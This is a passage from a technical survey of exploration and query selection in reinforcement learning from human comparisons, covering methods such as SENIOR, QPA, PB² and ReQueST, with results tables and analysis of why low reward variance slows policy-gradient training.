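Uncertainty about the reward can be high in places that have nothing to do with the task. Ni and colleagues plotted where the robot's hand went while learning to turn a door lock, and found that RUNE's agent showed no clear concentration around the lock. Their own method, SENIOR, pays the policy for visiting places that are common in the judged segments but rare in its recent experience. For a hand position x, the bonus is based on the ratio

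$$g(x) = \frac{f_P(x)}{f_E(x)}$$

where f_P estimates how densely the judged data cover the area around x, and f_E how densely the agent's experience does. If f_P is 0.6 in two places, and f_E is 0.2 in one and 1.2 in the other, the ratios are 3 and 0.5. SENIOR rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays as in RUNE. By step 200,000, its agent had concentrated on the area around the lock.

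SENIOR also chooses which pairs the judge compares. It first looks for segments in which the hand moves a lot, then for pairs whose hand movements differ in direction. The idea is that a person can easily judge such a pair, whereas comparing two segments in which the arm barely moves reveals little about the task. The main experiments can't show whether this makes judging easier, because the scripted judge never makes mistakes.

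Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to MRN. The final success rates, averaged over six tasks, were:

| Base method | No addition | With RUNE's bonus | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 60% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 70% | 97% |

These differences are large, and MRN with SENIOR had the highest success rate on every task. Part of the improvement comes from choosing better pairs. Removing either the bonus or the pair selection from the MRN version made learning less efficient, though both reduced versions still beat plain MRN. The bonus helped most in Handle Press and the pair selection in Door Lock. With both parts, MRN reached nearly 100% success in Door Lock after 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

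The policies also worked on a real robot arm, where MRN with SENIOR opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts and the best competing method did so in 55%. Ni and colleagues chose the best policy from all the random seeds of each method, so this tests how well one good policy transfers, but not how reliably each method produces one.

SENIOR's bonus would not have helped in the corridor, because the density f_P is high only near states the judge has already seen, and no segment had contained cells 5 to 7. The bonus addresses a later problem, where a good state has appeared in a comparison but the policy rarely returns to it. RUNE, or a plain novelty bonus, is better suited to finding that state initially, so the two kinds of bonus could complement each other.

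### Rewards for randomness

A bonus can also keep an agent doing something from which it learns nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off its display. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

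Inspection is more informative than play, because an agent that inspects can still produce random digits by flipping coins, while an agent that plays can't recover the answer that inspection would have given. Yet a bonus for unpredictable observations favours play, because the agent can't predict each new digit. A bonus for rarely seen observations also favours play when the agent sums it over 64 or more steps.

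The second result arises because a count-based bonus favors variety, even though it shrinks as each observation becomes familiar. Viteri and colleagues use a bonus of roughly 1/√n for the n-th occurrence of an observation. Seeing one symbol N times therefore earns about 2√N in total, while seeing four symbols N/4 times each earns about 4√N, twice as much. This difference remains even after the agent has nothing left to learn about the display.

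Maximising state entropy, as PEBBLE's exploration phase aims to do, can fail in a similar way. In a separate three-state example, every policy that maximises state entropy moves to a random, uninformative state, stays there, and never takes the action that would reveal an unknown fact about the environment. The states visited vary across runs but provide no evidence about that fact.

Viteri and colleagues study policies that maximise each bonus exactly, so they don't show that a trained policy would end up this way. The Meta-World experiments hardly test the objection, because the simulated arm follows fixed physics and has no random display in view. The objection would matter more for a camera-equipped robot in a busy room.

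One response is to reward the agent for what it learns instead of what surprises it. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the next flip still carries one bit of surprise, but it reduces uncertainty about the coin's bias by less than a thousandth of a bit. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses based on this reduction fall to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. In the alarm example, an agent rewarded for information gain does choose inspection, provided that it discounts later gains or adds them up over a limited time.

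RUNE's bonus belongs partly to this family. It depends on disagreement about the reward, so a random display should stop producing a bonus once the three reward models have learned that it doesn't matter to the judge. But Driss and colleagues observed that reward ensembles lose diversity quickly, so the bonus can disappear while the reward models are still wrong about the states that matter. The display may also keep producing a bonus if each new pattern looks different enough for the models to disagree again.

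### Paying the policy to enter doubtful states

Disagreement between the reward models is highest where there is little evidence, and their mean reward is also least reliable there. RUNE therefore draws the policy towards states where the learned reward may be badly wrong. Averaging the networks makes false rewards less attractive, as in the two-room grid, but adding their standard deviation makes uncertain states more attractive again.

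While people are still comparing segments, the bonus is meant to lead the policy to states where the learned reward may be wrong, so that their comparisons can correct it. RUNE shows them the pairs of segments on which its reward models disagree most. After each update of the reward models, it recalculates the bonus for all stored experience. Once the comparisons have settled a state's reward, visits to that state no longer receive a bonus, including visits made long before.

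A bonus for visiting new states is dangerous when no comparison of those states follows. In the runs with fewer comparisons, Liang and colleagues stopped asking the judge partway through training. A bonus that continued after that point would reward the policy for entering states that nobody was going to judge. It would also change the task, since the best policy for the reward plus the bonus need not be the best for the reward alone. Caron and colleagues make the same point about lasting bonuses in general, and this is the main argument for letting them decay.

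A weakness of decay schedules is that they depend on the number of training steps, not on what the agent has found. At RUNE's fastest decay rate, the bonus is almost gone after 5,000 steps, even if the policy hasn't reached a good state. At the slowest rate, the bonus may continue after the comparisons run out. Tying its weight to the number of comparisons left, and setting it to zero when none remain, would make sense, but none of these experiments tried this. A new policy trained on the frozen reward model should not receive the bonus, because a judge no longer corrects the model's errors in the states the policy visits.

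### Judging behaviour that never happened

With an exploration bonus, the policy has to visit an uncertain state before anyone can judge that state. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that lets people judge states without the agent visiting them. ReQueST first uses random rollouts to train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The world model then generates imagined rollouts, and people label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward ensemble learns from the labels, and the agent plans its actions using the learned reward and the world model.

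ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined rollout:

- Rollouts on which the reward models disagree most, because labels there are likely to change the learned reward.
- Rollouts with the highest learned reward, so that people can catch false rewards before an agent exploits them.
- Rollouts with the lowest learned reward, which supply examples of unsafe states.
- Rollouts as different as possible from those already labelled.

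For each kind, an optimiser searches for the rollout τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J measures how well the rollout serves its purpose, and p(τ) is its probability under the world model. A high λ keeps the rollout realistic, while a low λ allows more unusual rollouts, which may be more informative but may also make no sense to the person labelling them.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users and three random seeds. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It starts next to the goal during training and next to the trap in the test. Reward models trained on real rollouts had no information about the trap. Their agents never completed the test and fell into the trap about 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent avoided the trap.

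The researchers designed this task to favour imagined behaviour. The task also needed the lowest possible λ, which let ReQueST place the agent anywhere in the square, whether or not the agent could have reached that spot. In a car racing game, however, the most realistic rollouts worked best. ReQueST again beat training on real rollouts, which rarely showed the car leaving the road. It also beat labelling random samples from the world model, so both imagining rollouts and choosing informative ones helped.

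For the method to work, people must understand the imagined behaviour, and the world model must be accurate where it matters. A simulator can sometimes replace the world model. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), for example, adapted ReQueST for a comparison and used the physics simulation directly. Without a simulator, someone has to collect data to train the world model. Random rollouts used for this can enter unsafe states, but one world model can serve many later tasks, so the data collection doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

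Random rollouts also limit what the world model can represent. This would not matter in the corridor, where about one random rollout in seven reaches cell 7. On the path of 20 choices, where any mistake leads to a dead end, only one in 1,024 reaches the eleventh choice. The world model would have almost no data about the second half of the path, so people would be judging predictions with little basis. Reddy and colleagues suggest that expert demonstrations could replace the random rollouts, which would supply the missing data if the expert knows the correct choices.

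## Comparing one policy's behaviour with that of a varied population

Exploration bonuses change where the agent goes, and ReQueST shows people behaviour that the agent never produced. Both leave open how closely the behaviour people judge should resemble the current policy's. Some researchers argue that comparisons of behaviour far from the current policy's are mostly wasted. Others argue that a policy gets stuck if people compare its behaviour only with more of its own, so they train several different policies to produce the behaviour people compare.

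### Judging only recent behaviour

The argument for staying close to the policy starts from the observation that elaborate rules for choosing pairs often do little better than random choice, which Christiano and colleagues had already noticed in 2017. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, describes several such rules. Besides ensemble disagreement, they include choosing pairs for which a single model's prediction is closest to 50–50, or pairs that are as unlike one another as possible.

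Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these rules often pick segments that no longer matter to the policy. PEBBLE and its successors choose segments from stored experience, much of which came from earlier versions of the policy. Judging those segments may make the reward model more accurate overall, but mostly in states the policy no longer visits.

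Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- The judge compares random pairs of segments from the latest few rollouts, usually ten. PEBBLE chose from the latest 100. In the two-legged walking task, a rollout lasts 1,000 steps and a new batch of comparisons arrives every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE's segments could therefore be up to five batches old, while QPA's all date from after the previous batch.
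- Half of the experience in each policy update comes from these recent rollouts and half from everything in storage. The policy therefore trains more on states where the reward model has fresh evidence.
- Each judged pair of 50-step segments supplies 20 shorter pairs with the same answer, which gives the reward model more training data.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the policy visits. Let α be the average error, over the same states and actions, in the training algorithm's estimates of future learned reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The estimates then differ from the true values by at most

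$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

on average. With γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, the first term is 100ε. Errors in states that the policy doesn't visit do not appear in the bound at all, which is the argument for spending comparisons on the states it does visit.

But the bound only covers the current policy's value. In the corridor, a reward model could be exactly right about cells 1 to 4 and still give cell 7 a reward of 0. For the policy that walks left and stays in cell 1, ε would be zero and α could be zero too, even though the policy earned 4 out of a possible 40.

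### What QPA gained

The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs with a scripted judge. The first six rows give the true reward, and the last three give the success rate in percent. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
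| Walker Run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped Run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid Stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
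| Door Open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task, and also in six further tests with other numbers of comparisons. The differences in the last three rows are much smaller than the standard deviations, so the evidence comes mainly from the walking and running tasks. The table shows the effect of all three changes together, but adding only the first change to PEBBLE also raised the true reward considerably in Walker Walk, Walker Run and Cheetah Run. In the same runs, Hu and colleagues found that the current policy was unlikely to produce the judged segments when they were chosen by PEBBLE's usual selection, and much more likely to produce them when they were recent.

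QPA again did better than PEBBLE in a small test with human feedback. Two people made 100 comparisons for Cheetah Run and could skip pairs they found hard.

In both Quadruped tasks, QPA at first beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after the comparisons ended. When comparisons continued throughout training, QPA often learned faster than the algorithm trained on the true reward, and it had a higher final score in Quadruped Run. These results are what one would expect if the reward model is accurate mainly near the current policy, because it would then need new comparisons each time the policy changes.

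### Old behaviour and unexplored behaviour

Hu and colleagues also tested what they call exploration in the choice of comparisons, drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from everything in storage and the rest from recent rollouts. The policies did worse, and Hu and colleagues conclude that looking for high-reward regions in this way can waste human feedback.

This is decent evidence against judging old behaviour, but it has little bearing on the kind of exploration a stuck policy needs. Storage contains only states the same agent has already visited, mostly when it was less skilled, so it could not supply cell 7 of the corridor.

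QPA depends on exploration by the policy, and it did worse when Hu and colleagues removed soft actor-critic's reward for random actions. They also warn that a very small store of recent rollouts can supply pairs too similar to be informative. Their results therefore favour judging the policy's current behaviour, provided that behaviour is still varied.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the states around the current policy matter most, but argues that existing comparisons cover them too thinly. As a policy explores, it soon produces rollouts unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's errors on those rollouts misdirect the policy's next update. The paper's method, PPE, sends the policy into rarely sampled states near its usual behaviour, then has the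 judge compare a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar rollouts. A 2024 workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, already combined this with a selection rule aligned to the current policy.

Zhu and colleagues report that PPE used comparisons and environment steps more efficiently than its baselines on continuous control tasks. This supports widening the data somewhat, but a better policy may not be close to the current one. In the corridor, the only unvisited cell next to the route 4-3-2-1 is cell 5. Cell 5 and its neighbours all have a true reward of 0, so judging cell 5 would not steer the policy towards cell 7. PPE should help most when each small step away from the current behaviour looks a little better to the judge.

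### One anchor and two explorers

PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, also uses judgements of recent behaviour, but the behaviour comes from a population of three agents. The agents share one reward model, and each has its own policy and stored experience. The judge compares segments from different agents.

One agent, the anchor, maximises the learned reward and nothing else, so it plays the role of QPA's single agent. The other two, which Driss and colleagues call explorers, also get a bonus for being distinguishable from the rest of the population. Explorer i trains on

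$$r_i(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \lambda \, \log q(i \mid s)$$

Here r̂ is the learned reward and q(i|s) comes from a discriminator, a network trained to predict which agent visited state s. If all three agents visit a state equally often, q is 1/3 for each and log q is −1.10. If explorer i makes 90% of the visits, log q is −0.11. Explorers therefore receive more reward in states that the other agents rarely visit. PB² rescales these values, limits them to the range −2 to 2, and multiplies them by λ, which is 0.25 in the locomotion tasks and 0.5 in the navigation tasks.

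A novelty bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar, but this bonus lasts as long as the other agents don't visit the state. To keep explorers from becoming different at the expense of learned reward, PB² gives the bonus only to an explorer whose recent learned reward per rollout averages at least 90% of the anchor's. An explorer below that threshold trains on the learned reward alone until it reaches the threshold again.

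New comparisons can change which behaviour the reward model scores highly. After each update of the reward model, PB² suspends the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps, so that all the agents can adapt to the new reward. It also copies the anchor's networks into both explorers after each batch of comparisons. This stops an explorer from drifting far from the task, but the explorers then have to diverge again each time. Removing the copying lowered performance in the locomotion tests.

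The 90% condition limits how far PB² can explore when the reward model is confidently wrong. In the corridor, the anchor's learned total is 6, so an explorer has to average at least 5.4. Walking right earns −2, so an explorer that walked right in more than 7.5% of its rollouts would lose its bonus.

That limit also depends on the overall level of the learned reward, which the comparisons don't determine. Adding 20 to every cell in the corridor changes none of the reward model's predictions, but it raises the totals for walking left and right to 146 and 138. Because 138 is more than 90% of 146, an explorer could now walk right every time and keep its bonus. PB² keeps each learned reward between −1 and 1, which restricts such shifts, but the condition is still stricter at some levels than at others.

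### Escaping from the wrong part of a maze

Driss and colleagues illustrate the benefit in PointMaze, where the agent pushes a point through a maze to a goal. They replace the usual reward for being near the goal with one that rises along the correct corridors.

QPA and PB² started with the same four comparisons, and both learned reward models that favoured the upper left of the maze, which is the wrong place to stay. QPA's agent spent more and more time there and was still there after 20 comparisons. In PB², one explorer had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. The judge preferred that route to the other two agents' behaviour, the reward model changed, and by the sixteenth comparison all three agents were heading for the better region.

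This is the failure seen in the corridor, and here a varied population fixed it. This is only one example, so the averages in the table matter more. They are true rewards over five seeds in PointMaze and in an open square where the agent must cross to the opposite corner. Higher is better. The last column shows a version of PB² that replaces the discriminator bonus with a reward ensemble.

| Task and comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | Ensemble version |
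|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 | −321 ± 95 |
| Square, 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 | −168 ± 46 |
| Square, 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 95 | −251 ± 82 | −214 ± 79 |
| Square, 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 | −116 ± 14 |
| PointMaze, 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 | 30 ± 57 |
| PointMaze, 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 | 73 ± 26 |
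| PointMaze, 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 | 118 ± 71 |
| PointMaze, 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 | 107 ± 75 |

PB² has the best average in six of the eight settings. It is slightly behind QPA with 10 comparisons in the square and comes last with 8 in PointMaze. With so few seeds, most of the differences between PB² and QPA could easily be chance. Only PB²'s leads with 4 comparisons in the square and 20 in PointMaze exceed twice their standard error. PB² also did worse in the square with 8 comparisons than with 6, which suggests the averages are noisy.

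QPA performs worse than PEBBLE in five of the eight settings, although it beat PEBBLE in all of Hu and colleagues' tests, which used at least 60 comparisons. With 4 to 8 comparisons in the square, QPA's results also vary far more between seeds than those of PB². One explanation is that the first few answers sometimes mislead a single policy, and later comparisons of its own behaviour then do little to correct it.

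RUNE performs worse than PEBBLE in six of the eight settings, so its modest average benefit in the robot-arm tasks may not extend to such small budgets.

Driss and colleagues seem to overstate the 90% condition when they say it guarantees at least the performance of a single agent. The anchor receives no bonus, but it shares the comparisons with two explorers, so the reward model is trained on less of the anchor's own behaviour than it would be in QPA. PB² also trains three policies and a discriminator, which takes more computation for the same number of comparisons.

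### When the judge guesses on close pairs

The locomotion tests used ten seeds and four tasks, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons. The scripted judge answered at random when the true totals of two segments, R₁ and R₂, were too close:

$$|R_1 - R_2| < \epsilon \, \max(R_1, R_2)$$

With a threshold ϵ of 0.1, totals of 50 and 46 lead to a coin flip because their difference of 4 is below the limit of 5. Totals of 50 and 44 still lead to the right answer. This imitates a person who can't tell similar performances apart.

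With a threshold of 0, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. As the threshold rose, PB²'s performance fell less, most clearly in Walker Walk and Quadruped Walk. In Walker Walk at a threshold of 0.1, its true reward was about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

QPA and PB² tied at 0, where the judge is perfect. This suggests that QPA's single agent was not stuck in these tasks, since PB² would otherwise have pulled ahead. PB²'s advantage at 0.1 therefore seems to come from pairs that are easier to tell apart. Segments from one policy's latest rollouts often have similar totals, so the judge's choice in many of QPA's comparisons is effectively random.

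The reason PB²'s pairs would avoid the same problem is less clear. The judge sees only 50 of 1,000 steps, and explorers with similar total rewards can do well at different moments. Their true rewards may also differ widely while the reward model is still inaccurate. If the learned reward matched the true one, an explorer that met the 90% condition would earn at least 90% of the anchor's total, and full rollouts from the two could be just as hard to tell apart. Measuring how many pairs fell below the threshold for each method would show whether PB² avoids the problem.

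All the judges in these experiments are scripts, so the results don't show that people would find PB²'s pairs easier to rank. A person might find two equally good gaits hard to rank however different they look. Letting people skip difficult pairs, as Hu and colleagues did, would also avoid some random answers, but people would still spend time watching the pairs they skip.

More variety was not always better. In Walker Walk with 100 comparisons, λ worked best between 0.1 and 0.25, and both 0 and 1 gave worse results. Three or four agents did better than two, but a fifth added nothing, perhaps because each batch had only ten comparisons to cover all the agents.

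### Choosing policies by sampling possible rewards

Unlike PB², dueling posterior sampling, which Novoseller and colleagues introduced in 2020, directly measures uncertainty about the reward. It maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over possible rewards given all the comparisons so far. In each round, it draws two reward functions from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks the judge which rollout is better. It then uses the answer to update the posterior.

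Suppose the posterior in the corridor matches the learned rewards in cells 1 to 4 and treats cells 5 and 6 as worth 0. For cell 7, which nobody has judged, it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Walking left earns 6. Walking right and staying in cell 7 earns −2 + 4r₇, which is better if the sampled reward r₇ is above 2. This happens in 16% of samples, so at least one of the two policies walks right in 29% of rounds. In those rounds, the judge usually compares the right end with the left end, which never happens with a stuck policy.

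The method explores in this way only while the posterior is wide enough. If the standard deviation for cell 7 were 0.5 instead of 2, the sampled reward would have to be four standard deviations above the mean for a policy to walk right, which would happen about once in 16,000 rounds.

According to *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the original analysis concerns cumulative regret over a limited number of episodes, the same kind of total as in BRIDGE's bound. The analysis relies on a Gaussian process regression model, in which the unknown values follow a joint normal distribution. A neural network reward model has no such posterior to sample from, so the guarantee does not carry over to the robot tasks.

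Driss and colleagues tested whether a reward ensemble could serve as a simple replacement, with each network treated as one sample. They gave each of PB²'s agents its own reward model from an ensemble and left out the discriminator bonus. In the open square, the networks' rewards soon looked much alike and the agents' routes overlapped. The locomotion results were very similar to QPA's, even though QPA is not designed to represent uncertainty.

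The ensemble did better in the navigation tasks. It beat QPA with 4, 6 and 8 comparisons in the square and about matched it in PointMaze, so it may have provided some useful variety when there was very little data. PB² still had the better average in six of the eight settings. Driss and colleagues conclude that ordinary ensembles represent uncertainty poorly, and the locomotion results support that. Networks trained on the same answers end up agreeing, even where the answers contain little evidence.

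### Starting from old comparisons

Agnihotri and colleagues study a learner that starts with N old comparisons and can then collect K new ones. Only the final policy matters, so the learner can explore freely, however badly its rollouts perform along the way. They measure success by simple regret, the gap between the final policy's expected true reward and the best possible.

The PSPL algorithm uses the old comparisons to form a posterior over both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. Like dueling posterior sampling, it then repeatedly draws two samples, runs the best policy for each and obtains a comparison. It also accounts for how reliable the person who made the old comparisons was, based on how consistently they chose the option they thought better and how well they knew the true reward.

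With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the main theorem bounds the simple regret, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\, S^2 A H^3 \ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\left(1+\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}\right)-\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}}}$$

where

$$\delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-\frac{N}{4}(1-\gamma)^3}$$

In this formula, γ is an upper limit on the probability that the person picked the worse rollout in an old comparison. Quadrupling the number of new comparisons roughly halves the bound. Adding old comparisons reduces it much faster if they are reliable. With γ held at 0.1, going from 20 to 40 old comparisons lowers δ₂ from 0.026 to 0.0007, which makes the bound about six times smaller.

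The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that, for every state and every step of an episode, some policy has a positive chance of being in that state at that step. The corridor doesn't meet this last assumption, because an agent that starts in cell 4 can't be in cell 7 at the first step.

The formula for δ₂ has no separate term for which states the old comparisons cover. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage makes the bound worse by raising the limit on the error probability. But a reliable person could make a thousand comparisons around cell 1 with almost no errors and provide no evidence about cell 7. The theorem is therefore not a reason to trust a large old dataset from one narrow policy, and the new comparisons would still have to provide evidence about the states that dataset misses.

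Exact posteriors are hard to compute, so Agnihotri and colleagues also built an approximate version. For each sample, it randomly drops about a quarter of the new comparisons and 40% of the old ones, adds random noise to its prior assumptions about the reward, and then fits the reward. Over five runs on each of two small benchmark problems, this version had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling that also started from the old data. More old comparisons and more reliable judges improved it further.

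The noise in the prior matters most for unvisited states. In the corridor, each sample would have different values for cells 5 to 7, and no number of comparisons from the other cells would make the samples agree. The ensembles that Driss and colleagues tested had no such safeguard, so their result doesn't rule out a better-designed ensemble. Testing one in PB²'s navigation and locomotion tasks would show whether the discriminator bonus is still necessary.

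## When an accurate reward model still gives the policy no signal

Most of the methods described so far are meant to produce a better policy by improving the comparisons, and therefore the reward model. This doesn't work when the reward model already ranks behaviour correctly but gives almost the same reward to everything the policy is likely to do, as in the corridor when the learned reward was 0 everywhere except in cell 7.

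### How reward differences drive learning

Take a policy that picks one output y from a finite set, such as one answer to a question. A softmax policy stores a number θ_y, called a logit, for each output and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Its expected reward V is the sum of π(z)r(z) over all outputs z. Raising one logit makes that output likelier and every other output less likely:

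$$\frac{\partial \pi(z)}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(z)\left(\mathbb{1}[z=y] - \pi(y)\right)$$

The term 𝟙[z=y] is 1 if z and y are the same output and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by r(z) and summing over z gives the slope of the expected reward:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\,V = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - V\right)$$

Training raises the logits of outputs with above-average rewards in proportion to each output's current probability. So even an excellent output barely affects the policy's parameters if the policy almost never produces it.

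The length of the gradient measures how strongly all the logits change together. A probability is at most 1, so π(y)² is at most π(y), and

$$\lVert \nabla V \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-V)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \pi(y) (r(y)-V)^2} = \sigma$$

The right-hand side, σ, is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. If the policy's likely outputs all earn about the same reward, σ is small and the policy hardly changes, even if its reward is far below the best possible.

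The reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in this bound. With two equally likely outputs, rewards of 1 and 0 give a σ of 0.5, while rewards of 0.501 and 0.500 give a σ of 0.0005. Both reward models rank the outputs the same way, so they get the same score on an accuracy test.

### A good output with probability 0.001

Suppose a policy chooses a good output, with a reward of 1, with probability 0.001 and otherwise chooses a bad one, with a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.001, and the reward's standard deviation σ is √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.032. The slope of the expected reward is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, for the good output's logit and about −0.001 for the bad output's. The gradient's length is therefore about 0.0014, well below the bound.

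The table shows how many gradient steps of size 1 the policy needs before it chooses the good output half of the time.

| Starting probability of the good output | σ at the start | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 510 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500,000 |

These numbers are for training with the exact gradient. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from samples, and this policy produces the good output once in 1,000 attempts. If the algorithm draws two samples at a time and learns from the difference between their rewards, 99.8% of the pairs contain the same output twice and provide no signal.

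The policy is on a plateau, where it improves so slowly that it looks stuck. This is not strictly a local optimum, because a small change does improve the learned reward. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), this kind of training eventually reaches the best policy if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, but it can take exponentially long, particularly when the best action starts with a probability near zero.

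Training is harder when the second-best output starts out more likely than the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies for the same three actions. When the best action started at a probability of 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those probabilities were swapped, the probability of the best action initially fell. The formula suggests that this happened because the second-best action was five times as likely as the best, so its logit could rise faster.

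### Randomness and supervised examples

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to models that write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The gradient for a given prompt is then at most σ^(2/3) times a factor that depends on the answer's length and on how much the logits change with the model's parameters.

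To check whether poor sampling was the real problem, researchers used classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained a network to give several labels for each example, then changed which label earned the reward. Reinforcement learning quickly found the rewarded label if the network already gave it for that example. When the network didn't, training made very little progress, even with the exact gradient. Supervised training on the right labels worked quickly in both cases.

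Adding randomness lowered the reward on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101. Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random, reduced this to between 0.044 and 0.077, and entropy bonuses also reduced it. A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537, and a shorter version of that phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, achieved 96% of that reward. A language model has so many possible outputs that extra randomness mostly produces more bad ones. A few good examples make the right kind of answer likely enough to reinforce.

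These experiments didn't use rewards learned from human feedback, so they test only the policy's side of the problem. They resemble the Atari results with demonstrations, where expert play gave the policy a better start and also gave the judge better clips.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how long training takes to raise the true reward. Their first theorem covers softmax policies that write one token at a time, with rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and very small steps. Let v be the variance of the learned reward (σ²) under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Raising the expected reward by an amount γ then takes at least

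$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{v^{1/3}}$$

The factor C depends on γ, the maximum answer length, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance makes the initial gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that it also limits how fast the gradient can grow. The proof needs both, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. The logits can become more responsive to the parameters during training, which could shorten the minimum time, but the researchers' experiments suggest that this doesn't make up for low variance in practice.

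For a policy with a separate logit for each output, they prove a sharper bound, which for a single prompt is

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{2\left(1 - e^{-\gamma/2}\right)}{\sigma}$$

In the example where the good output starts with probability 0.001, the formula implies that raising the expected reward to 0.5 takes at least 14 steps. It actually takes about 510, so low variance guarantees that learning is slow but isn't enough to predict how slow.

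Their second theorem, for the same simple kind of policy, compares two reward models. One ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward, so training can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high reward to one good output and ranks almost everything else backwards. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of outputs, or 0.2% with 1,000 outputs, yet it trains the policy faster, provided that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is not too strong. Even then, training time grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good output, so training is slow with either reward model if the policy almost never tries that output.

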